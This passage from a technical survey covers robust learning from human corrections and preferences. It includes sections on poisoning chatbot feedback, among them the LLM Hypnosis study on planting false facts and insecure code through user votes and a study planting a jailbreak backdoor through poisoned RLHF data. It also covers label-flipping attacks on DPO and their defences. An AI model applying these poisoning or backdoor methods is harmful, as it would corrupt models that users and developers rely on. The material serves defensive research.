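where μᵢ is the suggested change and sᵢ is its variance, which is small when the language model is confident. The prior variance vᵢ is about α for features that the person mentioned and close to zero for the others.

Suppose someone makes the push (3, −1) while saying "closer to the table", and the language model identifies the right feature but its estimate of how much to change the weight is very uncertain. Then sᵢ is large and the change is about vᵢΔΦᵢ, which is the basic update with a separate step size for each feature. If vᵢ is 0.1 for the table and 0.001 for uprightness, the table weight rises by 0.3 and the uprightness weight falls by only 0.001.

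If the language model is very confident instead, the weight moves by almost exactly μᵢ, and the push hardly matters. The formula doesn't cap μᵢ, so a confident misreading of one sentence could do as much damage as a hard push.

In simulated driving past a traffic cone and a puddle, the error in the learned weights was 0.59 with the basic update, 0.30 when words were used only to select features, and 0.08 with the full method. On a simulated arm, selecting features reduced the error only from 0.102 to 0.100, while the full method reduced it to 0.044. Much of the gain therefore came from the changes the language model suggested rather than from separating the intended part of the push from the rest.

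Fifteen non-experts then used a steering wheel and their voice to teach a simulated car. The full method learned more accurately than the basic update or a version that left the push out of the update formula. One participant told the car to stay away from an obstacle while mistakenly steering towards it, and the combined update didn't learn the wrong lesson. However, participants didn't find the method significantly easier to use, and the researchers had shown them the behaviour to teach.

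Other corrections can also provide evidence of which part was intended. Li and colleagues had the robot look for the objective that best explains a whole series of pushes, including how much effort the person spent on them. In the grocery-bag example, a push that squeezes the bag makes sense if the person's next push relieves the squeeze. Their method conveyed people's objectives better than methods that treated each push separately or looked only at the final path. The scene edits that Ngui and colleagues proposed also remove some of the ambiguity.

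The timing of an intervention is also informative. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, assume that the person thought the robot's behaviour was getting worse shortly before stepping in. They also assume only that the corrected path is better than the one it replaced, not that it is ideal. Across 876 corrections from 120 people, comparing the paths was particularly useful for inferring the person's goal, while the behaviour before the intervention helped predict when people would correct the robot. Combining both kinds of evidence did well at both tasks, even for people not included in the training data.

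Timing could in principle help with the tilted cup, because a tilt that began only when the person touched the arm cannot have been their reason for touching it. But Wang and Fitzgerald tested whether a robot could locate a goal on a flat surface, not whether it could separate intended from accidental changes in features.

### What each method needs to know in advance

All these ways of interpreting a push rely on assumptions that the designer supplies before the first correction.

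| Method | What the designer supplies, besides the initial features | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | A common scale for the features | The robot updates the wrong weight |
| Relevance estimate | Example pushes with a known purpose, for each feature | The robot ignores sincere pushes or learns from irrelevant ones |
| StROL | Likely preferences, a model of people's errors, or both | The advantage over simpler rules shrinks or disappears |
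| QuickLAP | A language model with well-calibrated confidence | A misunderstood sentence can move a weight a long way |

One-at-a-time learning needs the least preparation, so it is a reasonable default when the designer knows little about the users. The relevance estimate is more useful if people are likely to want things the robot has no feature for. StROL suits a robot with a few common tasks, such as putting cups on plates, because the designer can list the likely objectives.

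The methods also differ in how much work it takes to add a feature later. For one-at-a-time learning, the designer only has to scale the new feature like the others. The relevance estimate needs a new set of example pushes from people, and StROL needs retraining. VT-Collab's training runs took between 10 and 105 minutes on an ordinary eight-core computer, so retraining is quick if the designer already knows how people's preferences about the new feature vary.

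## Limiting corrections in unfamiliar situations

A learner judges how badly a correction fits by comparing it with a prediction. In an unfamiliar situation, the learner has no reliable prediction, and each correction has high leverage because few others contradict it. A false correction therefore does the most damage in unfamiliar situations. A designer can limit this damage by giving corrections in those situations less weight, regardless of their content.

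### Measuring unfamiliarity

The learner first needs a record of which feature differences it has already seen. It keeps this record in a matrix:

Σ = λI + ΔΦ₁ΔΦ₁ᵀ + ΔΦ₂ΔΦ₂ᵀ + …

Here I is the identity matrix, λ is a positive number that acts as a prior, and each product ΔΦΔΦᵀ is a table of every feature in one correction multiplied by every other. The unfamiliarity of a new feature difference is its norm in Σ⁻¹:

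u = √(ΔΦᵀΣ⁻¹ΔΦ)

Suppose λ = 1 and an arm has received 99 corrections of (1, 0), which concern only the laptop, and 3 of (0, 1), which concern only height. Then Σ is a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 4. Another laptop correction has an unfamiliarity of √(1/100) = 0.1, and another height correction has an unfamiliarity of √(1/4) = 0.5.

Counting the corrections for each feature would not be enough. If a hundred corrections of length 1 had all moved the cup away from the laptop and upwards by equal amounts, the arm would have plenty of data on both features but could not infer which of them people cared about. Another correction in the same direction would have an unfamiliarity of 0.1, but one that moved the cup away from the laptop and equally far downwards would have an unfamiliarity of 1, the same as if the arm had never been corrected.

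### Weights that ignore the answer

He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, proposed giving each piece of feedback the weight

w = min{1, α/u}

where α is a threshold that the designer chooses. (It has nothing to do with the step size.) Their learner receives a numerical score for each option it picks and fits its weights by least squares. The table applies the rule to the arm above with α = 0.1. The last two columns show how far the learned weights move if someone alters the score by 1.

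| ΔΦ | Unfamiliarity u | Weight w | Movement without weighting | Movement with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.10 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Without weighting, a false score about height does twenty times as much damage as one about the laptop. Weighting reduces this to about five times. The arm still learns faster about height, as it would with a Kalman filter, but the difference is smaller.

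Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, adapted the rule to choices between two options. Their learner repeats four steps:

1. Fit the weights θ to all the labels so far, counting each label w times.
2. Pick the two options with the highest total estimated reward, plus a bonus that grows with the unfamiliarity of the difference between them.
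3. Calculate w for this pair.
4. Receive a label that records which option the person preferred.

Before step 4, an adversary sees the pair and the person's true choice, and can flip the label at most C times in T rounds. Because the weight w depends only on the pair, the adversary cannot give a false label more weight by making it look plausible, as they could if w depended on misfit.

### Why a flip adds at most α

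For choices, the matrix also includes the weights and a constant κ:

Σ = λI + κ(w₁ΔΦ₁ΔΦ₁ᵀ + w₂ΔΦ₂ΔΦ₂ᵀ + …)

κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns a difference in reward into a probability of choice. For the logistic curve, it is 0.105 if rewards never differ by more than 2.

Di and colleagues measure the error in the learned weights as √((θ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ − θ*)), where θ* is the vector of right weights. This measure counts errors more heavily in directions where the learner has more data. If Σ's diagonal entries are 100 for the laptop weight and 4 for the height weight, an error of 0.1 in the laptop weight counts as much as an error of 0.5 in the height weight.

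The learner finds θ by solving

λθ + Σᵢ wᵢ(σ(ΔΦᵢ·θ) − oᵢ)ΔΦᵢ = 0

where Σᵢ is an ordinary sum over the labels, and oᵢ is 1 if the label favours the first option and 0 otherwise. Flipping a label changes oᵢ by 1, so it changes the sum by wᵢΔΦᵢ. The effect on the error bound is at most the norm of this change in Σ⁻¹, which is wᵢuᵢ when the label arrives. By the choice of wᵢ, that is never more than α. Later labels can only add to Σ, so the effect cannot grow afterwards.

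C flips therefore add at most αC, even if they all push in the same direction. With high probability, the total error is at most

√λ·B + αC + √(d·log((1 + 2T/λ)/δ)/κ)

where B is the greatest possible length of θ*, d is the number of features, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The last term comes from the ordinary randomness of people's choices.

This limit depends on every label being 0 or 1. If people give scores instead, altering one score by 1,000 can add as much as 1,000α, so He and colleagues define C as the total size of the alterations rather than their number. A designer who uses scores would also have to clip them to limit the influence of any single score.

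### Choosing α

A large threshold α lets each flip do more damage, while a small one makes the learner discount so many honest labels that it learns slowly. Di and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total amount by which the rewards of both chosen options fall short of the best available one. With β as the error bound above, the regret in one round is at most 2βu. Summing this bound over all rounds gives a term proportional to β√T from labels with full weight and another proportional to β/α from labels with reduced weight.

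They set

α = √d/(C√κ)

which makes αC equal to √(d/κ), about the same size as the error from ordinary randomness. For an arm with two features and κ = 0.105, α is 0.44 if the designer expects 10 flips and 0.044 if they expect 100. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret is then at most

(d√T + dC)/κ

The first term of the bound covers learning and the second covers flips. Over 10,000 rounds, the first is proportional to 100 and the second to C, so a hundred flips only double the bound. Earlier methods for scores had a bound in which C multiplied √T. With a hundred flips, that bound would be proportional to 10,000, which doesn't rule out choosing badly in every round.

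Because the bound is divided by κ, it is weak when some preferences are very clear. If rewards can differ by up to 4 instead of 2, κ falls from 0.105 to 0.018 and the bound becomes about six times as large. Di and colleagues give a second algorithm for the logistic curve that removes κ from the term that grows with time. However, κ stays in the term for flips, because an adversary can wait for comparisons where the curve is nearly flat.

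### A limit that no algorithm can beat

Di and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on this bound in general, except by constant and logarithmic factors. For the part of the bound that comes from flips, they consider d options, one of which is best and the rest equally good. Comparing two of the equally good options gives a random answer, and the adversary makes the first C comparisons involving the best option random too.

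Suppose there are ten options and C = 20. In the first 50 rounds, the learner compares two options at a time, so options appear 100 times and at most five of them can appear 20 or more times. If the best option is among the others, the learner has no data that distinguishes it from the rest. The learner keeps losing reward for a number of rounds proportional to dC, however it picks its comparisons.

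### Simulated attacks

In simulations with 32 options, five features and 2,000 rounds, Di and colleagues let the adversary flip 45 labels. The adversary flipped the first 45, flipped labels at random, flipped only those that agreed with the true preferences, or made one poor option win every comparison. Averaged over ten runs, the weighted method did better than three existing methods. One of these picked its pairs by the same rule but did not weight the labels, so beating it is good evidence that the weights themselves helped.

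The researchers tuned the existing methods for each attack but set the weighted method's threshold from the number of flips alone. When they raised that number from 20 to 200, regret grew roughly in proportion, as the theory predicts. However, the simulated preferences matched the model exactly, and the learner knew how many flips to expect.

The proofs also assume that reward is a weighted sum of known features. *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits and Markov Decision Processes* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) extends the method for scores to more general reward functions. It replaces Σ with a different test, which treats a case as unfamiliar if two functions can nearly match on all the earlier data and still differ on that case. The regret from corruption again adds to the regret from learning instead of multiplying it, but the amount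 added depends on how complex the set of possible functions is.

### When the number of flips is unknown

A designer rarely knows how many labels an attacker will flip. He et al. and Di et al. therefore replace C in the formula for α with a tolerance, C̄, which is the largest number of flips the designer wants to withstand. If the number of flips stays within the tolerance, the regret bound is (d√T + dC̄)/κ. If it exceeds the tolerance, the only remaining guarantee is that regret grows no faster than the number of rounds, which is true of any algorithm.

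The table shows the bound for 10,000 rounds as a multiple of d/κ, again without constants and logarithms.

| Tolerance C̄ | No flips | 50 flips | 500 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| 100 | 200 | 200 | No guarantee |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,100 |

The tolerance loosens the bound even if nobody attacks. A tolerance of √T only doubles the bound, but the share of labels it covers shrinks as T grows, from 1% of 10,000 labels to 0.1% of a million. Protecting against a fixed share of flipped labels requires a tolerance proportional to T, and then the bound no longer guarantees that the learner improves over time.

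No algorithm can avoid this trade-off. He et al. proved that if an algorithm's regret without corruption is at most R in every problem, there is a problem in which corruption of order R/d makes its regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T. An algorithm that learns at a nearly optimal rate from clean data has R of about d√T, so corruption of order √T is enough to cause this growth.

When a learner chooses repeatedly between options A and B, and B appears worse, it has to choose B rarely to keep its regret low, perhaps 100 times in 10,000 rounds. An adversary who sees each choice can make B look worse, even if it is better, by falsifying only those 100 results. The learner's data are then the same as if B were worse, so it keeps choosing A and loses reward in nearly every round.

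To tolerate more corruption, a learner has to keep testing options that look bad. He et al. point out that an algorithm could accept regret of order T^0.75 on clean data in exchange for more protection. Over 10,000 rounds, this would raise both the regret and the amount of corruption the algorithm can tolerate about tenfold.

The trade-off also depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker who must decide what to corrupt before seeing the learner's choice has to prepare a false result for B in every round, in case the learner picks it. He et al. show that in this setting their method, combined with an existing technique for selecting among algorithms, can match the known-corruption bound without knowing the amount of corruption in advance. That amount includes false results prepared for options the learner did not choose.

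### Honest news from rare cases

The main objection to this weighting is that it also discounts honest corrections about anything new. The formula does not measure whether the person is trustworthy, although Di and colleagues describe their weights as a form of scepticism towards untrustworthy feedback. An honest person's first correction about a cat asleep on the desk gets the same low weight as an attacker's would.

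Suppose the arm has a feature for distance from the cat that no correction has yet involved. Under He and colleagues' rule for scores, with λ = 1 and α = 0.1, the first correction of length 1 has an unfamiliarity of 1 and a weight of 0.1. If the correction implies a weight of 1 on the cat feature, the learned weight on that feature rises from 0 to 0.09, compared with 0.5 if corrections were not weighted.

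Later corrections count more than earlier similar ones, because each correction makes the next more familiar. After ten corrections that agree, the learned weight is 0.55, compared with 0.91 without weighting. After about 180, a new correction about the cat counts fully. The earlier ones keep the low weights they received on arrival, so the first 180 together count as much as about 99 full corrections. Recalculating the old weights might help, but the proofs require each weight to be fixed before its label arrives.

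This recovery is quick enough for a platform that collects thousands of comparisons a day, but too slow for a robot arm in one household. If only one correction in a thousand concerns the cat, the arm will need about 180,000 corrections before it gives a new one full weight. This most disadvantages people whose needs involve features that hardly anyone else corrects, such as a wheelchair user in an office where everyone else stands.

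Di and colleagues' learner partly makes up for this by choosing its own comparisons, since its bonus for unfamiliar pairs leads it to ask about them more often. An arm that waits for people to push it cannot do the same, but it could ask for confirmation whenever it gives a correction a low weight. This would help honest users more than someone who bumped the arm by accident.

### Several raters and rare bad outcomes

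Collecting labels from more people reduces random error but not a bias they share. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, consider M sources that each compare the same pair of paths in every one of K rounds. A source's probability of preferring one path may differ from the ideal probability, as long as these differences add up to at most ω over all rounds. With weights like He and colleagues', the regret is at most of order

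√(K/M) + ω

Over 10,000 rounds with ω = 10, the bound is 110 for one source, 60 for four and 20 for a hundred. It never falls below 10, however many sources there are, and Shi and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid regret of order ω. They also constructed a case in which a learner that pools all labels equally, and allows only for random error, has regret of order ω√K, or 1,000 in this example.

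A constant bias uses up the budget ω quickly. A source whose probabilities are always one percentage point off uses 100 units of it over 10,000 rounds and 10,000 units over a million. The regret bound then grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

Flipped labels are more costly when a designer cares mainly about bad outcomes. Ni and Lai study a learner that tries to maximise its average reward in the worst share q of its runs, such as the worst fifth. Their regret bound is of order

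(d/κ)√(K/q) + dC/(κq)

For average reward over the worst fifth of runs, the term for flips is five times as large as for average reward over all runs, while the term for random error is only about 2.2 times as large. For the worst 1%, the factors are 100 and 10. An error in the learned reward that affects only the worst runs changes their average more because fewer runs are averaged.

Ni and Lai tested their method on a small simulated problem with 6,000 rounds, 20 flips and q = 0.2. Average regret was between 2,603 and 2,700 under four kinds of attack, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 for a version that allowed for the same number of flips but gave every label full weight.

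A third version, which ignored the possibility of flips, sometimes had lower regret than either because it allowed for less error and so explored less. But its error estimate was wrong. With 80 flips, its range of plausible weights failed to contain the true weights throughout the run in all ten trials, whereas the weighted method's range always did. A designer who looked only at regret would have chosen a learner whose range of plausible objectives excluded the right one.

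## Poisoned feedback and limits on each person

Reducing the weight of unfamiliar comparisons limits what one false label can do, but an attacker can send many labels. Each piece of this poisoned feedback can be as small and ordinary as honest feedback, so a cap on single updates may never affect it. For example, capping updates at length 3 changes none of the attacker's eight gentle pushes from the first section.

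### False answers from ordinary votes

Some companies train new versions of their chatbots on users' ratings. *LLM Hypnosis*, an MIT study by Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), tested whether someone with an ordinary account could use such ratings to teach a model something false. The attacker can write prompts and vote on the model's answers, but cannot write the answers or edit the training data.

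The researchers mainly used Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on 2,000 rated answers, 200 from the simulated attacker and 1,800 from a public dataset of ordinary feedback. The training method, KTO, uses individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead of comparisons between pairs of answers. They then asked the model about the same subjects without the attacker's prompts.

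| What the attacker promoted | Share of multiple-choice answers that matched it | Share of open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 51% or 65%, depending on the prompts (5% before) | No effect |
| False financial news | 81% (34% before) | No effect |
| Insecure computer code | 53% | 60% |

The model's score on a short general-knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check of its abilities would not have revealed the attack.

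The open-ended results are much weaker for invented facts. A model that picks a false statement when someone offers it may still not produce it unprompted. The researchers saw no effect on open-ended answers about the animal or the news with up to 5,000 items, even when 40% were poisoned. With 10,000 items, half poisoned, 16% of the answers contained the false claim. Insecure code was easier to promote, perhaps because the model could already write it and only had to do it more often.

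The attack also worked less well with DPO, which learns from pairs. Hillel and colleagues report false answers in 11% of multiple-choice tests and 5% of open-ended ones. They call this comparable to KTO, but 11% is far below 51%, and it is unclear from their wording whether the 11% is a rate or an increase over the original model. They tried only one DPO configuration, so DPO may be more resistant in general or only in that configuration. Companies may also filter votes before training on them, which the study did not simulate.

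### Why honest votes may not cancel false ones

Diluting the false votes helped little. When the researchers mixed 100 poisoned items about financial news with 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false answer 73% of the time. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned items rather than their share of the data.

Hillel and colleagues suggest that this happens because the attacker's votes all push the model in the same direction, so their effects add up, while honest votes on other subjects push it in mostly unrelated directions and don't cancel them. The basic update for the robot arm works the same way. A hundred false corrections of (−2, 0) lower the laptop weight by 20, no matter how many corrections people have given about height. Only honest corrections about the laptop would raise it again.

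The clean data came from a general collection of conversations, so the experiment does not show how many honest votes on the same subject would stop the attack. If the hypothesis is right, the attack works best on subjects that few honest users ask about.

Earlier experiments had seemed more reassuring. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) considered a dishonest rater who wants to plant a backdoor, a secret phrase that makes an otherwise safe chatbot comply with harmful requests. They altered part of a public Anthropic dataset and used it to train Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

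The reward model was easy to corrupt. After 0.5% of the data (212 conversations) was altered, the smaller reward model preferred the safer answer only 42.5% of the time when the phrase was present, down from 73.3%. Its accuracy on ordinary conversations did not fall.

Corrupting the final chatbot took about 5% of the data, ten times as much. The rater labels answers only while the company collects data for the reward model. In the next stage, the chatbot writes new answers and the reward model scores them, so the rater can no longer choose which answers get a high score. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that this kind of training tolerates some poisoning because it has to tolerate ordinary disagreement among raters. Poisoning 3% of the data was enough when the attack covered a single harmful topic, or when the second stage went through the data twice.

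Two passes through the data at 3% poisoning expose the chatbot to more poisoned prompts than one pass at 5%, yet they produced a weaker backdoor. Rando and Tramèr therefore judged the share of poisoned data more important than the number of poisoned prompts, which is nearly the opposite of the MIT finding. The two results may be compatible. In Rando and Tramèr's clean data, people chose the less harmful answer, which directly opposed the attack, and the MIT hypothesis also predicts that such data should weaken the attack. Rando and Tramèr also repeated the same poisoned items, whereas the MIT researchers varied the number of items.

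### When flipped labels can steer a model

We can calculate how the effects of false labels add up for a simple kind of preference learner. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study DPO with fixed features and an attacker who can flip labels in a finished dataset but cannot add comparisons.

Let P be the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. Apart from DPO's constant factor β, the correct label pushes the weights by (1 − P)ΔΦ. The flipped label pushes them by PΔΦ in the opposite direction. Flipping the label therefore changes the total push by

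(1 − P)ΔΦ + PΔΦ = ΔΦ

whatever the model currently believes. The attacker's task is then to find comparisons whose feature differences add up to the right total.

That total depends on how strongly the original labels resist. Suppose the weights are already where the attacker wants them, and let g be the combined push that the original data would exert on them there. The flips have to cancel g. If the features of each output have length at most 1, no feature difference is longer than 2, so the attacker needs at least

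‖g‖/(2β)

flips. With ‖g‖ = 20 and β = 0.1, that is 100. Because g is a sum over comparisons, ten times as many honest comparisons of the same kind raise the minimum roughly tenfold. Honest comparisons about unrelated features don't raise it, which fits the MIT hypothesis.

The attacker may need many more flips than this minimum, because feature differences that point in different directions do not add up efficiently. Let B be the largest change that one flip can cause, and let μ be the greatest similarity between any two of these changes, from 0 for unrelated directions to 1 for the same or opposite directions. K flips can then change the total push by at most

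B√(K + μK(K − 1))

With B = 1, a hundred flips can change it by at most 10 if μ = 0, 33 if μ = 0.1 and 100 if μ = 1. If ‖g‖ exceeds this limit by more than the error the attacker can accept, no choice of K labels will work. But μ depends on the two most similar comparisons in the dataset, so one nearly identical pair makes the limit almost useless. Yang and colleagues also give a limit based on all the changes together, which is less sensitive to a single pair.

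The researchers tested the theory on 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, in which people chose between replies on the website Reddit. After seven flips, retraining produced a model very close to the attacker's target. It was a distance of about 0.012 from the target and 0.224 from a model trained on the original labels. But the researchers had defined the target by choosing seven flips in advance, so they knew a successful attack existed. The experiment does not show how many targets an attacker could reach in practice.

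### Attacks while the system is still asking

An attacker can also interfere while a system is collecting preferences. *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) considers a learner that compares each new path with one fixed reference path. The learner collects human answers about a pair only if its remaining candidate reward functions disagree about it, and it collects several to average out random error. The attacker changes some of these answers before they reach the learner.

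The altered answers make every behaviour except the attacker's target look worthless. The researchers prove that, with high probability, the learner settles on behaviour that is nearly the best possible under this false reward. As the attack succeeds, the attacker alters answers less often, because the learner spends more of its time on the target behaviour and the attacker doesn't need to change honest answers about it.

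A learner could do nearly as well as possible under the false reward without copying the target behaviour, so the researchers add a second bound. If the learned behaviour's total reward is within ε of the best possible and a path has H steps, the probability of any set of paths differs from its probability under the target behaviour by at most ε/H. With ε = 0.5 and H = 50, the difference is at most one percentage point.

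The defence in the same paper raises the learner's reward estimates by an amount that depends on how many answers the attacker could change. This keeps the learner trying behaviours that false answers have made look bad, much as He and colleagues recommend in their analysis of corrupted scores. Yang and colleagues prove that the defence works against any attacker who changes no more answers than the designer assumed, and they report that it behaves like the ordinary method when nobody attacks. As with similar defences, the designer has to estimate in advance how many answers an attacker could change.

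### Trimming the most influential pairs

If a dataset is already complete, the designer can instead remove the comparisons whose labels would do the most damage if flipped. Yang and colleagues proposed this defence for DPO in October 2026. Flipping a label reverses the feature difference without changing its length, so the designer can rank the comparisons by this length before training and remove the top K. Unlike Hölder-DPO, which looks for labels that fit badly, this method doesn't use the labels, so an attacker who can only flip labels cannot influence which comparisons it removes.

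A softer version keeps the K longest comparisons but gives them less weight. The weight of the comparison with rank r is

e^(−(K + 1 − r)/τ)

where τ controls how gentle the reduction is. With K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, the longest comparison gets a weight of 0.09, and the weights rise to almost 1 at the cut-off.

Trimming can shift the gradient more than the attack it prevents. Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons, of which 100 have feature differences of length 2 and the rest have length 0.5. With β = 1, an attacker who flips the 100 longest can change the average gradient by up to 0.02. If the designer removes those 100, an attacker who flips 100 others can change it by only about 0.005. But removing 100 honest comparisons can itself change the gradient by up to 0.025, according to the paper's general formula. The combined guarantee of 0.03 is weaker than ordinary DPO's 0.02, and trimming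 gives a weaker guarantee than ordinary DPO for any dataset. Trimming is therefore worthwhile only if the model would have learned little from the removed comparisons that it can't learn from the rest.

The experiments are consistent with this. The researchers trained simple models on 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences and flipped 30% of the labels, which they describe as a stress test, not an estimate of what happens in practice. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a model trained on the original labels, so lower is better.

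| Attack | Without trimming | Soft version | Full trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips the longest comparisons | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.018 |
| Flips labels to reach a chosen target | 0.130 | 0.123 | 0.118 |

In the second row, all three methods also include a penalty for moving away from the starting weights.

The first attack hits exactly the comparisons that the defence removes, so it shows the method at its best. Against the targeted attack, full trimming reduced the divergence by only 9.3%. With smaller attacks, the loss of honest data sometimes outweighed the protection. The guarantee holds only if the designer sets K at least as high as the number of flips, but a higher K removes more honest data. The proofs cover only models with fixed features.

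### Adding up what each person contributes

Trimming and capping are both applied to corrections one at a time. A designer can instead add up all of a person's corrections before applying a limit. In the arm example, the eight gentle pushes add up to (−16, 0). If the robot clips this total at length 3, the laptop weight falls by 0.3 instead of 1.6. More pushes by the same person in the same direction have no further effect.

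If each user of the chatbot in the MIT study were limited to the influence of ten ordinary votes, the attacker would need 20 accounts to give 200 votes their full effect. The limit would also apply to honest users, including someone with 20 good corrections to make.

Lipschitz resilience guarantees that F people can move a score by at most F·L, however many times each of them votes.

This guarantee is harder to achieve when people use different scales. Suppose Anna scores three paths 1, 2 and 5, while Ben scores them 10, 20 and 50. They agree about the paths, but Ben's numbers are ten times as large. The designer has to bring the scores to a common scale before combining them, and an attacker can target that step too, since a few false scores might change how everyone else's scores are rescaled.

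### How Mehestan finds a common scale

Allouah and colleagues solve this problem with a voting method called Mehestan. It has four steps:

1. Stretch each person's scores so that their lowest becomes 0 and their highest becomes 1.
2. Correct the scale of each person's scores by comparing them with other people's scores for the same items.
3. Shift each person's scores up or down in the same way.
4. Combine the resulting scores for each item with a quadratically regularised median.

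After the first step, Anna and Ben both have scores of 0, 0.25 and 1. If Carla has scored only the first two paths, as 1 and 2, the first step turns her scores into 0 and 1, which exaggerates the difference. Anna's scores for the same two paths differ by 0.25, so she in effect votes to shrink Carla's scores to a quarter of their size. Everyone else who gave the two paths different scores casts a similar vote.

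Mehestan combines these votes using the estimate described earlier, which clips scores to a range around a regularised median and then averages them. It combines the votes for the shifts the same way. A dishonest person can therefore affect a result through their own scores and through other people's scales and shifts. Mehestan uses a limit of L/7 in each of these calculations to keep the person's total effect within L.

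The protection requires a lot of participation. Allouah and colleagues prove that if everyone agrees apart from their scales, Mehestan recovers the shared scores once the number of people who have scored each item exceeds

(8/L) × (largest difference between scores / smallest nonzero difference)²

This also requires every two people to have scored at least two of the same items, with each person giving those two items different scores. For four items with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, the ratio in brackets is 4, so L = 0.1 gives 1,280 people per item. Halving L doubles this number. The number from the formula is always enough, but fewer people may be enough in practice.

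The researchers tested Mehestan with 150 simulated voters and 300 items. The honest voters agreed about the items but used different scales. In the tests with attackers, each honest voter scored only about 8% of the items, while the attackers all submitted an identical set of random scores covering every item. Even without attackers, an ordinary median of the raw scores failed to recover the true ones because the scales differed. Mehestan with L = 0.1 was slightly less accurate than a version with no limit when everyone was honest, but clearly more accurate when there were attackers, who could distort the common scale if there was no limit.

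When scores were extremely sparse, Mehestan did worse than a median of scores put through only the first step, because too few people had scored the same items to correct one another's scales.

### Voting rights when accounts may be fake

A limit of L per person protects a system only if nobody can pretend to be many people. With L = 0.1, someone who creates a thousand accounts can in principle move a score by 100. Tournesol, where users compare YouTube videos, therefore gives each account a trust score before counting its votes.

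According to *Solidago*, which describes Tournesol's system, an account gets a trust score of 1 if its owner confirms an email address from a domain where it is hard to obtain several addresses. The World Health Organization's domain qualifies, for instance, but a free email service does not. Users can also vouch for one another. A user with trust t who vouches for n people passes on

0.8t/(5 + n)

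to each of them, and nobody's trust can exceed 1. If a fully trusted user vouches for one friend, the friend receives 0.13. If the user vouches for 100 fake accounts, they receive less than 0.01 each and 0.76 in total.

Fake accounts can vouch for more fake accounts, so the system also needs a limit on the whole chain of vouches. The researchers prove that one user's vouches can add at most four times that user's own trust to the rest of the network. A dishonest user with a trust of 1 can add at most 4 units of trust, no matter how many accounts they invent.

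Tournesol's users wanted people without trusted addresses to have a say as well. For each video, the system adds up the trust of everyone who has compared it, with private comparisons counting half, and calls the result T. It then hands out extra voting rights, up to a total of

2 + 0.1T

by raising everyone below a certain level to that level. No single account can have a voting right above 1. If 20 fully trusted users have publicly compared a video, T is 20 and the extra rights add up to at most 4. Four untrusted newcomers would each get a full vote. A thousand fake accounts would get 0.004 each, and together they would count as much as four people.

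With L = 0.1, 4 units of voting rights can move a video's score by at most 0.4 in the final step. On Tournesol's public scale, which runs from −100 to 100, this could still take a video from 0 to 37. The rule also lets an attacker who cannot control the score remove nearly all the influence of honest newcomers who have not yet earned any trust. Ten newcomers would normally get 0.4 of a vote each on this video, but if an attacker adds 990 fake accounts, each newcomer gets only 0.004, the same as each fake account.

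Tournesol gives comparisons that a user keeps private half the voting right of public ones, because outsiders cannot check them for manipulation. This is a difficult compromise, since people who fear retaliation for their opinions have the best reasons to keep them private. Tournesol also uses a low quantile of people's scores instead of the median, so a video that half the community loves and half hates ends up below one that nearly everyone considers good.

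The system uses a modified form of Mehestan to bring users to a common scale. Only the 100 most active users with a trust of at least 0.1 determine the scale, because most users have compared too few videos and the full method would be too slow for Tournesol's small server.

In simulations, untrustworthy users vouched for one another and wanted the opposite of what honest users generally preferred. A small L kept the final scores positively correlated with the true ones even when honest users were apparently in the minority (the paper's text has a "majority of trustworthy users", which seems to be a slip). When most users were honest, a larger L gave more accurate scores. In the simulations, every account with a trusted email address was honest, so the results don't cover attackers who control some of those accounts.

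Tournesol has used the system since September 2023. By the paper's 2024 version, more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons of 35,000 videos, so the average video had appeared in about 11 comparisons. With so few, one extra voter can have a large effect, and a limit that holds with few voters is more useful than one that depends on an honest majority.

### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

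Differential privacy was designed to stop outsiders from learning what a particular person contributed to a dataset. It also limits each person's influence, because a result that depends strongly on one person's input would reveal that input. A system is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε.

A designer can achieve this for a single learned weight in four steps:

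1. Add up all of one person's contributions.
2. Clip the total so that it can move the weight by at most L.
3. Combine the clipped totals of all the people.
4. Add random noise to the result.

The usual noise follows a Laplace distribution, whose density at a distance x from its centre is proportional to e^(−|x|/b). Moving the centre by L changes the density at any point by at most a factor of e^(L/b). Setting b = L/ε makes this factor e^ε, the most that ε-differential privacy allows. Allouah and colleagues note that adding this noise makes any Lipschitz-resilient voting method differentially private. Tournesol does not add it to the scores it displays.

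The guarantee weakens quickly as more people act together. F people can move the weight by F·L, so they can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^(Fε). The table uses ε = 0.1 and an outcome that has a 1% probability without the attackers, such as a laptop weight low enough to be dangerous.

| Attackers | Largest factor | Highest possible probability of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
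| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 30 | 20 | 20% |
| 50 | 148 | No limit |

Clipping still limits fifty attackers to moving the weight by at most 50L before the designer adds the noise. Fake accounts weaken both guarantees because each account counts as another person.

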